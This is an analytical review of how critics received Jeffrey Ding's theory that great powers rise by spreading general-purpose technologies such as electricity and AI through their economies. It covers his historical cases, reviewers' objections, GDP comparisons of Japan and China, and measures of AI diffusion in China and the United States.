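# Reception and criticism of Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory of great power competition

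## What Ding argues and how the book was received

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines how technological revolutions reorder the world's leading economies. He argues that economic leadership goes to the country that adopts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely across its economy. That country need not have invented the technology or dominate the new industries that grow up around it. Ding bases the argument on case studies of three industrial revolutions and a statistical comparison of countries, then applies it to the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. He had already set out the theory in his 2021 Oxford thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*. His starting point was that scholars had long linked technological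 revolutions to power transitions, in which one great power overtakes another, but had seldom looked at how the first produces the second.

### Two theories of technology and power

A general-purpose technology (GPT, unrelated to the language models of that name) has three properties, which Ding listed in an interview with the news magazine The Wire China: it keeps improving, it has uses in most parts of the economy, and it depends on complementary inventions. An electric motor, for example, does little for a factory until someone redesigns the machines, and often the whole floor, around it. Electricity, the steam engine and the computer are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies. Ding does not think electric vehicles qualify, however large the industry becomes. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he said that advances in AI are changing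 the electric-vehicle business, for instance by predicting when parts will need maintenance, but advances in electric vehicles are not transforming AI.

Ding also splits technological change into three phases. Invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion is the spread of the result through a population of users. He grants that the innovation phase may matter most for a new drug. But the potential users of a general-purpose technology are nearly all the firms in a country, so most of its economic effect comes only with diffusion.

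Ding opposes leading-sector theory, which emphasises innovation. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising the theory. Ding explains its logic by comparing a country to a firm that brings out the first smartphone, sells it around the world at a monopoly profit for a few years, and reinvests the money before competitors catch up. According to the theory, a country rises in the same way, by dominating a young and fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles for Britain, chemicals for Germany, and consumer electronics for Japan.

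Ding's alternative, GPT diffusion theory, differs from leading-sector theory on three points. First, the gains from a leading sector come early, while the monopoly lasts, whereas those from a GPT come late, after decades of adaptation. Second, the phase that separates winners from losers is innovation in the older theory and diffusion in Ding's. Third, leading-sector theory predicts that productivity gains will cluster in one or two industries, while Ding's theory predicts gains across many. This last prediction is the easiest to check against historical data, and Ding relies on it in both the British and the Japanese cases.

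### From invention to economic leadership

The causal chain from a new GPT to economic leadership is long, as electricity shows. Ding said in 2024 on the podcast of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, that about four decades passed between the first electric dynamo and the wave of productivity growth that electricity brought to the American economy. Wellisz dates the generator to 1871. Lighting came early and changed daily life, but the larger productivity gains came later, from factories.

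Ding argues that before a GPT can spread, a country needs people who know how to apply it. He calls the education and training systems that widen the pool of such engineers "skill infrastructure." These systems relieve talent shortages. They also standardize scattered know-how, which helps the makers of the technology and the industries that use it share information and develop together.

Adoption is slow because it means reorganising work. Ding described the American factory floor in ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast from a European trade-policy think tank. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines off one central engine through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, factories first used a "group drive", in which separate electric power sources each served a cluster of machines. The large gains came only after years of trial and error,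 with the "unit drive", which gave every machine its own electric power and let owners rearrange the floor. Ding distinguishes this intensive adoption from the kind reported in headlines, where one employee plays around with ChatGPT and the company announces that it has adopted AI.

Once enough industries have made the change, productivity rises across the economy, and a country that sustains this longer than its rivals becomes the economic leader. Ding measures economic leadership by both size and efficiency. He follows Kennedy in holding that countries win economic leadership first and then convert it into military and geopolitical influence. The claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. Ding asks how new technology raised British productivity above that of Britain's rivals, supposing that technology drove the rise at all. He does not offer a full explanation of why Britain became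 a great power.

Ding's theory is most selective in its focus on skills. He acknowledges that other things affect how fast a country adopts a GPT, including average income, common technical standards and competition between firms. He chose skills partly because talent, as he told The Wire China, "permeates everything". These skills came from mechanics' institutes and evening lectures in the First Industrial Revolution, from American land-grant colleges and technical schools such as MIT and Stevens in the Second, and from university degrees in computer science in the Third. Ding therefore defines skill infrastructure by its function, which lets him compare a night class in 1820s Britain with a software degree in 1980s America.

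### The historical cases

Between about 1760 and 1840 Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. Ding attributes this to the spread of mechanisation, a GPT that cheap iron made possible. Britain had more engineers with a general knowledge of applied mechanics than its rivals had, and they carried iron machinery from one industry to the next. As Wellisz summarises Ding's evidence, textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity, industrial production and income per head, although the familiar account credits cotton, whose output surged after the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding also questions whether coal explains Britain's lead. He told ECIPE that the Netherlands had cheap coal too by the time iron machinery took off, but still took less advantage of the machines.

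In the second case, from 1870 to 1913, the United States overtook Britain. Germany dominated world production of synthetic dyes, the most science-based industry of the day, and Americans went to German universities for chemistry doctorates. But American total factor productivity, which measures efficiency after accounting for added labour and capital, passed Britain's, while Germany's never did. Ding credits America's rise mostly to interchangeable manufacture. New machine tools could cut wood and metal so precisely that a broken rifle could be repaired with just a new part, and the method spread from rifles to sewing machines and bicycles. American schools such as MIT similarly turned processes like crystallisation into a general discipline, chemical engineering, which served petroleum and food preservation as well as dyes.

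Electricity explains less of the American rise up to 1913 than its place in the theory suggests. The productivity gains from electrification took four decades from 1871 to arrive, just before the First World War, so they came too late to contribute much. Interchangeable manufacture has to explain most of the rise.

Ding's third case is an economic power transition that did not happen. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and prominent American commentators expected it to threaten the economic leadership of the United States, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding attributes this to the industries that used information technology intensively, where Japanese total factor productivity grew far more slowly than American, although it grew about as fast in the industries that produced information and communications technology. Japanese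 firms sold electronics worldwide, but Japan lagged in using computers and trained and attracted too few software engineers to close the gap. In a statistical chapter, Ding then looks beyond the great powers to examine whether countries with better software-engineering education also computerise faster.

From these cases Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to gain from AI. He told ECIPE that it is "very well positioned" to lead in adopting AI at scale, chiefly because it has many more universities able to train average AI engineers. He sees the contest as a marathon of adoption, and he thinks both governments have drawn the wrong lesson from industrial history. China has hit its targets for research spending more reliably than those for education, while the United States worries most about its breakthroughs leaking abroad. Ding considers education policy a form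 of strategic industrial policy for a general-purpose technology.

### Prizes and reviews

The book won the 2025 Lepgold Book Prize, which Georgetown University gives to the best book in international relations published in the previous year. GW Today's *GW Professor Wins Lepgold Prize* (2025) notes the prize's emphasis on work that helps with critical policy problems. Chong's *Technology Diffusion, Not Innovation* reports that an audience member at the award event in November 2025 asked whether cultural differences, which play little part in the theory, explain why countries adopt technology at different speeds. The publisher also lists a book award from a section of the International Studies Association and the book's selection as one of the outstanding academic titles of *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, and as one of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' reads of the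 year. The *Choice* reviewer called the book "brilliant" and ranked it among the most important in its field for years.

Other reviewers valued the history most. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, judged the case studies perhaps the most persuasive part of the book and found the Japanese chapter particularly effective. Japan is a better test than Britain because it had the leading sectors and no power transition followed, whereas Britain led in both cotton and mechanisation, so its rise fits either theory. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, made the same point in an *Asia Policy* roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which also raised several objections.

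FAI quotes Daniel Drezner as a proponent of the leading-sector view, citing a sentence that traced hegemony to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". But in his contribution to the *Asia Policy* roundtable, Drezner found Ding's argument persuasive that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors and too little to GPTs.

Wellisz focused on policy and drew from the book a case for teaching technology to less-skilled workers. That stretches Ding's argument a little, since his theory concerns average engineers, though he did recommend investing in community colleges and certificate programmes when ITIF asked him for advice to the next president. Meacci (2025), reviewing the book in *International Affairs* under the title *Technology and the rise of great powers*, called the study timely and valued its attention to the "humble, yet essential" process of diffusion. The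 abstract of her review lists Germany with Britain and the United States as countries that reached productivity leadership through diffusion. In the publisher's summary, too, America and Germany both overtake Britain. Neither description fits well with Ding's account, which uses Germany's failure to pass Britain in total factor productivity as the main evidence against the leading-sector reading of its chemical industry.

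Journals in the history and social study of science have also reviewed the book. Greene (2026), in *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, opens with Joe Biden raising a champagne glass at the groundbreaking of a Taiwanese chip plant in Arizona, a clear example of leading-sector policy. In *Dynamis*, Xudong Gao of Tsinghua University calls the book a "landmark contribution" in his review *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). Gao sees the theory confirmed in China's vocational training, which he credits with producing millions of technicians with AI-related skills. So a reader can accept the theory and still be more optimistic about China than Ding is.

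### How new the argument is

Some of the book's admirers doubted that its central idea is new. Wei and Solingen wrote that the diffusion argument is "not necessarily novel". They pointed to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1958 urged investment in industries with strong links to suppliers and customers because technology spreads along those links. They also cited Joseph Schumpeter, Carlota Perez and Nathan Rosenberg as forerunners. The long delay before a technology pays off is also an old finding, which Drezner traced to Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn in the 1950s. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, called the book's emphasis "familiar and welcome", since David Edgerton had already urged historians in *The Shock of the Old* (2007) to stop equating technology with invention and to study what people use.

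Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, recognised the subject from his own book on long-wave theory. According to that theory, which goes back to Schumpeter, innovations arrive in clusters, spread through the economy and drive a cycle of growth before the next cluster arrives.

Ding concedes much of this. He names Edgerton as an inspiration and says he also drew on Rosenberg, Joel Mokyr, Maxine Berg and other historians. He takes from the long-wave writers the idea that innovations cluster in time. He told ITIF that he differs from them because they focus mostly on the innovation phase and the country where the breakthroughs happen, while he studies the decades in which a technology reaches small firms in places like Iowa, where he grew up. This contrast is somewhat too neat, since Atkinson credited Perez, a leading long-wave theorist, with good work on diffusion in the same conversation.

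Ding has a stronger claim to originality in the question he asks of this older material. Hirschman wrote about economic development and Edgerton about technology in everyday use. Ding asks why one great power overtakes another, and proposes a mechanism that depends on training ordinary engineers. Wei and Solingen accept that this link between GPTs and skills is new. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding says that the theory also changes what scholars need to explain. Scholars using leading-sector theory would ask why some countries are better at guarding their inventions or training the best scientists, while those using his would ask why some are better at producing large numbers of competent engineers. This defence works only if GPTs and leading sectors are clearly different, but Gao, who was enthusiastic about the book, found that they overlap in some of its tables.

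## Objections to the concept, the cases and the missing politics

GPTs are easy to confuse with leading sectors. In the *Asia Policy* roundtable of October 2025, Drezner counts steam engines and electricity among the leading sectors of the first two industrial revolutions, although Ding treats electricity as the prime example of a GPT. Electricity was both a fast-growing new industry and a source of power for other industries, so the label depends on which role an observer considers. The reviewers challenged Ding on the concept and many other points, and he replied in the same issue.

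### Spotting a GPT in advance

Drezner objects that the theory works only in retrospect. He writes that the contrast with leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference" unless analysts can tell beforehand which technologies will prove general-purpose. He imagines that green technologies become more widely used than AI. Different institutions would probably be needed to spread them, so a government that had followed Ding's advice and trained AI engineers would have prepared for the wrong technology.

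Ding replied that nobody can forecast GPTs with perfect precision, but that researchers have found ways to identify them before their full effects arrive. His main example is a patent measure from Sergio Petralia's *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (2020), which scores each technology on three properties close to those in Ding's definition. Petralia measures room for improvement by how fast patenting in the technology grows. To measure range of use, an algorithm searches all other patents for vocabulary peculiar to the technology. If the language of electric motors turned up in patents for looms, lifts and dental drills, electricity would score highly. He measures complementarity by how often a single patent combines claims from the technology with claims from others. Ding mentions only the vocabulary search in his reply.

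Petralia tested the measure on early twentieth-century electrical technology and on computers and communications, which scholars already regarded as GPTs. Such a test can show whether known GPTs score well, but not how many other technologies scored just as well and then had little impact, which a government choosing between candidates would want to know. Researchers could check this with Petralia's dataset *GPT Indicators* (2020), which covers every class in the American patent system for each year since 1920. They could list the technologies that scored high in 1925 or 1960 and track how each one later developed, but Ding cites no such study.

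Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied similar criteria to AI. They identified AI patents among American patents of 1990–2019 in four ways: by keywords such as neural networks and robotics, by citations to AI research, by the World Intellectual Property Organization's method, and by a classifier from the US patent office. All four sets qualified as a GPT, which supports Ding, but only 1.37% of the 732,000 patents appeared in every set. The overlap could not have exceeded about 7%, because the keyword set has only 54,000 patents, but the roughly 10,000 shared patents are still less than a fifth of that set. That such different sets all qualified may mean that AI is general however one defines it, or that the test is easy to pass. Patenting had slowed in recent years in two of the sets and sped up in the other two.

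Job advertisements may be a better early sign of a general purpose technology than patents. Like Drezner, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2021), in *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology*, start from the problem that the label usually comes after many years of hindsight. They compare machine learning with other emerging technologies by the range of industries that advertise for people to work with it, and by how important and widespread the research jobs are. Job advertisements are also closer to Ding's mechanism than patents are, because they show firms looking for people with the skills.

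Any measure will leave some uncertainty. The economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey observe in their review of the concept, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, that biotechnology showed its potential early, while the computer, built for specific uses, took people by surprise. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. Drezner goes too far in calling the theory purely retrospective, because early measures can at least shorten the list of candidates, though a government cannot yet use them to predict which candidate will succeed.

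### Older doubts about the concept

Economic historians had questioned the concept of general-purpose technologies (GPTs) well before Ding's book. Alexander Field titled a 2008 paper "Does Economic History Need GPTs?", and Bekar and colleagues quote the objections he published in 2011. Field argued that the range of a technology's uses does not determine its importance. The cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and very little effect. He also doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify one category, and he thought some theorists had the history wrong, crediting the dynamo with making commercial electric power possible when the critical invention was the steam turbine.

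Bekar and colleagues defend the concept of a general-purpose technology (GPT) by defining it more strictly. A GPT must have no close substitutes, which excludes the pen. They also define it as an evolving body of knowledge, such as how to generate and distribute electricity, so no single machine or date defines it. They accept that technologies lie on a continuum and that some cases will always be doubtful, as they are when economists classify industries as monopolies or oligopolies.

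This is a reasonable defence of the category, but it gives Ding only limited support. Bekar and colleagues admit technologies with one generic use, provided most of the economy uses them. Their examples are the railway, the motor vehicle and the three-masted sailing ship, whereas Ding, on ITIF's podcast, gave automobiles as an example of a leading-sector product. Bekar and colleagues also expect several GPTs to be active at once and to affect each other, which makes it harder to credit a country's rise to any one of them. Their definition leaves out productivity. They count lasers as a GPT, although lasers fitted into the existing economy without much disruption, and the newer formal models of GPTs do not require a productivity surge. Ding's causal chain ends in such a surge, so he has to demonstrate it in each historical case and cannot infer it from the GPT label.

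Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. They found that its spread brought no general boost to productivity and that the gains varied widely between countries and industries. Ding's theory predicts differences between countries, and he could add that a factory may use plenty of electricity without rearranging its floor to exploit it. The differences between industries are harder for his theory to explain, because he expects a GPT to raise productivity across industries.

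### Institutions and politics

Wei and Solingen suspect that Ding infers good skill infrastructure from the success it is supposed to explain. They would like him to say in advance which institutions work: what leads universities to reform their curricula, what attracts and keeps skilled teachers, and what makes universities and industry coordinate.

Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He falls back on defining skill infrastructure by its function, which stayed the same while the institutions changed. This is a weak answer to the charge of circularity. If skill infrastructure means whatever made the necessary knowledge more common, any country where a GPT spread will turn out to have had some. The claim becomes testable once someone measures training separately from adoption. Ding does so for computers in his statistical chapter, so the objection has more force against his account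 of the earlier revolutions.

His reply also contains the more precise idea that decentralised systems may respond faster when a GPT creates demand for new skills. He had applied this idea to Japan in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with the technology newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that a new GPT often requires a new engineering discipline, and that American universities were freer to build courses in computer science than Japan's more rigid and centralised ones. Researchers could test this idea on countries outside his case studies.

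Drezner objects more broadly that the argument is "devoid of politics", because countries in it either spread a GPT or fall behind, and nobody has to choose between policies or accept the downsides of a choice. Ding answers that the benefits of diffusion policy go to dispersed interests, while support for a leading sector benefits a narrower group. He had told ITIF that chipmakers and large technology companies will lobby for policies that favour their own sector, but a policy that helps every city and industry a little has no concentrated faction behind it. Atkinson, his host, gave the example of the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories. An early version would have significantly expanded a federal programme that helps manufacturers adopt new technology. The expansion was dropped, while the factories received $49 billion.

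The argument explains why governments in general neglect diffusion, but a theory of power transitions also has to explain why some neglect it less than others. Ding's example doesn't help with this, because the country with the lobbying problem is the one he expects to lead. He also says little about who loses from diffusion, though Drezner had mentioned both losers and winners. When the slow change from iron to steel in the nineteenth century came up on ChinaTalk, as a case where new technology threatened the customs and hierarchies of a trade, Ding agreed that a GPT would multiply such resistance across every industry it touched. He preferred to leave vested interests aside because they are hard to measure and all advanced economies probably have some. The second reason is not enough to exclude them, since all advanced economies also have engineers and his theory depends on some having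 more than others.

Wei and Solingen use the word "firewalls" for political barriers against diffusion. Their example is the effort by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy, which they think could become a general-purpose technology. Ding's reply does not cover such barriers. The lack of a lobby can explain neglect, but a firewall exists because somebody wants to stop the technology.

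Ding does not answer Wei and Solingen's questions about foreign dependence either. A country can train plenty of engineers and still rely on foreign platforms, standards or components that a rival could withhold. Wei and Solingen also ask why a leading power would let technology spread to a challenger, as the United States did with China for several decades. Ding mostly assumes that the technology will be available to everyone. He told ITIF that no single country will control all innovations in AI, because AI is an entire research field. Even if he is right, a country can hold a rival back by controlling one essential input. Hötte and colleagues cite research warning that countries without access to critical components of AI may be unable to realise its benefits, and they say large-scale data and computing resources may be essential. Ding also does not address Wei and Solingen's questions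 about whether democracies spread technology better than autocracies, and whether wars prepare the way for diffusion.

### Japan, China and the arithmetic of size

David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan never had much chance of overtaking the United States. By his figures, Japan had 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States had 350 million, so Japan would have needed about three times the American income per head to match America's GDP. China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American income per head.

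Kang's figure for the US population is too high. Lawrence (2018), in *Demographics of Japan*, puts it at 227 million in 1980 and 334 million in 2020, so it cannot have been 350 million in the 1990s. In 1995 it was about 266 million, compared with Japan's 125 million. Japan therefore needed a little more than twice the American income per head to match the US economy in size. Equitable Growth's *The United States Economy Today in the Transpacific Mirror* (2014) also mistakenly gave Japan a third of the American population. The correction does little to help Ding's case, because hardly anyone expected the Japanese to become twice as rich as Americans.

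Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He follows the political scientist Michael Beckley, whose indicator multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which is the same as multiplying population by the square of income per head. With four times the American population, China would match American GDP at a quarter of American income per head, but it would need half to match the United States on Beckley's indicator (4 × ½ × ½ = 1). Ding is therefore right that a quarter of American efficiency would not be enough. But Japan, with about 0.47 times the American population, would have needed 146% of American income per head to match the United States on the same indicator, so Kang's point about population holds even on Ding's own measure.

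Ding also argues that China has further to go than Japan had at its peak. He says Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level in the first half of the 1990s and its total GDP reached 71%, whereas China's GDP is now around 65%. The two Japanese figures must use different measures of GDP, because a country with about half the people and 85% of the income per head has an economy only about 40% as large. Ding takes the 71% from *Where Did Japan Go?*, a blog post by the same military historian, Lawrence (2018), which compares the two countries' 1995 GDPs in current dollars, $5.449 trillion and $7.664 trillion. At those exchange rates, Japan's GDP per head was about 50% higher than America's. The 85% is plausible only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for Japan's higher prices.

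The comparison looks like this when each row keeps to one basis, with the United States at 100:

| | GDP per head | Total GDP | GDP × GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1995, market exchange rates | 151 | 71 | 108 |
| Japan, early 1990s, purchasing power | 85 | 40 | 34 |
| China today, market exchange rates | 16 | 65 | 11 |
| China today, purchasing power | about 33 | about 130 | about 42 |

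The last row assumes that China's economy is roughly 30% larger than America's at purchasing power parity, in line with the usual international estimates. At market exchange rates Ding is right by a large margin, but the same figures would mean that Japan had overtaken the United States by 1995, which would invalidate his case study. Japan's 1995 figures mostly reflect a strong yen. In Lawrence's table, Japan's GDP rises from 32% of America's in 1985 to 71% in 1995 and falls back to 48% by 2000, which is faster than relative output changes.

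Purchasing power is the better basis for comparing efficiency, and by that standard China has already passed Japan's peak on the combined measure. This does not depend much on the exact estimate, since China overtakes Japan's score once Chinese income per head reaches about 29% of the American level. That threshold is lower if Japan's income per head was nearer 70% of the American level than 85%, as Equitable Growth's 30% gap implies. China remains far behind where Japan was only on income per head.

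Japan is therefore a poor example of a power transition that might have happened, because its size all but ruled one out, but it is still useful for testing explanations of productivity. Ding told ChinaTalk that Japan reached about 90% of American total factor productivity before stalling in the 1990s. Its small population does not explain the stall.

Kang gives another explanation for the stall, which he calls cultural in a broad sense. He argues that Japan grew comfortable and put off reform. He calculates that its economy grew by 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019, and that at 3% it would have been almost five trillion dollars larger by the end. Ding does not address this explanation in his reply, although he had accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that fiscal and monetary policy played a part. General complacency does not fit well with Ding's evidence that the shortfall was in industries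 that used information technology, not in those that made it. A failure to reform particular industries would fit better, and it would compete directly with Ding's skills-based explanation.

Kang also uses one of the book's own figures to question its conclusion. Ding attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, and Kang takes this to suggest that China may have more room to catch up than sceptics allow. Ding answers that China's productivity is still far below America's, but a low level is compatible with fast growth. Ding also told ChinaTalk that much of China's growth came from urbanisation, an advantage now fading. This is a better answer to Kang, because moving workers from farms to factories raises measured productivity but a country can do it only once.

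### Advice with a forty-year lag

Drezner's last worry is that if a GPT takes decades to pay off, a power transition begins decades before anyone can see it, and even the most far-sighted politicians have no incentive to plan that far ahead. Ding offers the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act as a counterexample, if the government fully implements them. That is a significant condition, because he had complained to ITIF that the Commerce Department was much more focused on the next round of export controls than on building a broad technical workforce.

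He is more convincing when he says that leaders can learn from scholarship what not to do. The United States does not need a forty-year plan to avoid turning away Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers. Even this advice faces the political obstacle Ding described, because the firms that might have hired those students are scattered and unlikely to campaign for them.

On the other points, Ding is unapologetic, writing that his job was to answer the book's question and that policymakers can do theirs. But he did recommend to ITIF that the government invest in programmes that help manufacturers adopt new methods, and said that other countries give small firms vouchers to bring in people from leading firms. Such programmes would also ease Drezner's problem of identifying the right technology, because a voucher can help spread green technology as easily as AI. Training large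 numbers of AI engineers is more specific to one technology, and would bring its full benefit only if AI turns out to be a GPT.

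## How diffusion is measured and whether China lags

Ding's advice to the United States assumes that the country already spreads new technology through its economy better than China does. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that debates about China's rise give too much weight to novel advances and too little to their spread. A country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at producing advances that are new to the world than at getting its firms, regions and industries to use them. Anyone who judged such a country by its research spending, publications and patents would overestimate how long it will keep rising.

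Ding cites the Soviet Union as a precedent. By 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of national output, according to a passage by Ding that the host read in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview from the Washington think tank EIG. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite, but the United States built an economy around satellites. Soviet enterprises had production targets and little reason to adopt new methods. Ding told ChinaTalk that the CIA had noticed this problem by 1969.

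Ding also cites statistical evidence for preferring diffusion indicators. In a 2011 study, the economist Michelle Alexopoulos found that research intensity and patenting tracked later productivity less closely than activities that spread information about new products and processes. One measure of those activities was the number of books published on a technology. The finding is plausible because publishers bring out manuals when they expect people to use a technology. Counting Chinese and American AI manuals would apply this finding more directly than the general index Ding used for China.

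### Sorting the indicators

In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Ding (2023) explains how he compared countries' innovation and diffusion capacity. He sorted indicators from the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, while diffusion capacity included the links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. China's average ranking was 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation.

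The testimony also included several other indicators:

| Indicator | United States | China | Year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation capacity | 11.9 | 13.8 | 2020 |
| Average rank, diffusion capacity | 26.9 | 47.2 | 2020 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 16 | 83 | 2017 |
| Universities with a paper at a leading AI conference | 159 | 29 | 2020–21 |
| AI papers written jointly by industry and academia | more than twice China's total | – | 2015–19 |

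The same subtraction gives the United States a deficit of 15 places. Part of the reason is probably size. A very large country needs only three outstanding universities and three big-spending firms to do well on those two indicators, however weak the rest are. A small, rich country can have excellent digital services without any leading research universities or firms. Large countries therefore tend to look better at innovation than at diffusion. Comparing China directly with the United States mostly avoids this problem, because both are large. They are 2 places apart on innovation and 20 on diffusion. The 20-place gap is less striking than China's 33-place deficit, but it is more relevant to a theory about rival powers.

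Averaging rankings also hides how much a country's rankings differ across indicators. A country ranked 10th, 20th and 111th on three indicators would average 47th, the same as a country ranked 47th on all three, although only the first has a serious weakness.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a podcast interview from spring 2025, Ding said that innovation and diffusion cannot be separated cleanly. He claims only that some indicators are closer to one than to the other. Links between universities and businesses, for instance, help firms both adopt existing ideas and invent new ones. Another researcher could reasonably sort the same indicators differently and get a larger or smaller deficit.

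He made a bigger concession in the same interview when he said the deficit should not be too surprising, because poorer countries generally spread technology more slowly. A ranking of about 47th may be roughly what one would expect from China's income, or even better. In that case, China is unusual because its research is so good for a middle-income country. But in Ding's theory, slow diffusion also keeps a country from growing rich. His averages cannot separate the two explanations, which would require comparing China with other countries at its level of income.

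### Older technology as a stand-in for AI

All the data in the table predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the first three rows do not measure AI. Ding uses older digital technologies as a proxy for it. He told the commission that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, smart sensors and key industrial software, although China had done very well with high-speed rail and mobile payments.

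This is a reasonable proxy up to a point. A factory that keeps its records on paper has little data to give a model, and a firm that struggled to install scheduling software will probably struggle with AI too. But a poor record with one technology does not always carry over to the next. Ding's testimony mentions the "advantages of backwardness", which sometimes let latecomers adopt a technology faster than its pioneers. Mobile payments look like an example, since many Chinese consumers went from cash to phones without relying on credit cards. Chinese firms with little old software to replace could conceivably do something similar with AI.

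Ding described a more direct measure to ChinaTalk: the time between 1% of firms in an early-adopting industry using a technology and adoption in the median industry reaching 50%. Researchers have tried to measure this for electricity and information technology. He called it hard work, which is why people fall back on anecdotes or research spending figures. By this measure, the diffusion of AI had barely begun. He cited a 2018 Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 3% of American companies had adopted machine learning.

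### Counting universities

Ding's evidence on AI is mostly about skills, which in his theory determine how fast a general-purpose technology spreads. He counts the universities that could train an average AI engineer. A university qualifies if at least one of its researchers has published a paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020–21, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones qualified, which he rounded to about 150 and 30 when he spoke to ITIF.

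On ChinaTalk, Ding gave much higher numbers, about 400 for the United States and 100 for China. Both counts come from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications, and use almost the same criterion. In the ChinaTalk version, the researcher must have published in one of the top three AI conferences, and Ding did not specify a period. A longer period would include universities that publish only occasionally, which may explain the larger totals. The United States leads in both counts, by about five and a half to one in the first and four to one in the second.

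The criterion is a strange way to measure average engineers, though, because a paper at a leading AI conference is frontier research. Ding defended it to EIG as a deliberately low bar, meant to show the depth of each country's AI talent beyond top universities such as Tsinghua and Peking University. But the bar still requires research, so a community college that taught hundreds of people to adapt existing models would not meet it, even though Ding wants the government to support such colleges. The measure also counts institutions rather than people, so ten universities with 50 AI students each would count ten times as much as one university with 500.

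Peterson (2023), an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave contrary evidence at the same hearing. Peterson reported that more than 50 AI institutes had opened at Chinese universities and that the education ministry was standardising an AI major at 440 universities. The 440 figure is fifteen times the number of universities Ding counted.

Ding answers that numbers of courses and graduates mean little without accounting for quality. He cites a 2019 study by Prashant Loyalka and colleagues that tested final-year computer science students in four countries, in which the Americans did far better than the Chinese. This is stronger evidence than the university count because it measures what students can do. He also said it was too early to judge the AI major. The ministry approved it in 2018, so the first students on a four-year course would have graduated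 around 2022 or 2023, after the period his data covers. By the time of the EIG interview, he was using the major as an example of central control, which he thinks makes universities slow to adapt when a technology changes direction. That could well be true, but central control also let the ministry start a new degree at hundreds of universities within a few years.

One of Ding's indicators has moved sharply since 2023. That year he told the commission to trust AI conference papers over journal papers because the field moves so fast, and he cited Stanford's AI Index, which showed a consistent American lead in conference papers. The South China Morning Post has since reported on a global AI conference that accepted 332 papers from Tsinghua alone. Some readers pointed out that mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers. This is evidence about elite research,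 not the breadth Ding emphasizes, but it does weaken his advice to the commission not to overhype China.

### Robots and the choice of yardstick

China can appear to lead or lag in robot adoption, depending on the measure. On the ITIF podcast, co-host Jackie Whisman cited her colleagues' report that China installed more robots in 2022 than the rest of the world. Ding replied that total installations ignore the size of the workforce. China ranks much lower on robots per worker, and lower still using the International Labour Organization's estimates of the labour force, which he considers more accurate. He added that Chinese firms sometimes install robots without using them effectively.

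Atkinson agreed with the correction but proposed adjusting for wages as well. A robot costs about the same everywhere, while the wages it saves vary widely. A $100,000 robot pays for itself in two years if it replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year, but takes eight if the worker earns a quarter of that. ITIF therefore modelled how many robots per manufacturing worker each country should have, given its wages. Chinese wages are roughly a quarter of American ones, and on this basis China's use of robots was quite high.

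Ding's measure is better for judging how automated Chinese factories are today, which affects their productivity. Atkinson's comes closer to measuring diffusion capacity, because it compares how readily firms adopt a technology when they have the same financial reason to do so. It could still overstate China's capacity if subsidies led firms to buy robots they did not need, and Ding's remark about poorly used robots suggests that some did.

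Victor Seow, the historian in the *Asia Policy* roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, asks what counts as successful uptake, "and according to whose metrics?" Ding treats diffusion as directly observable, while Seow thinks politics and interpretation shape what people record as diffusion. Systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven, and their owners tend to overstate them.

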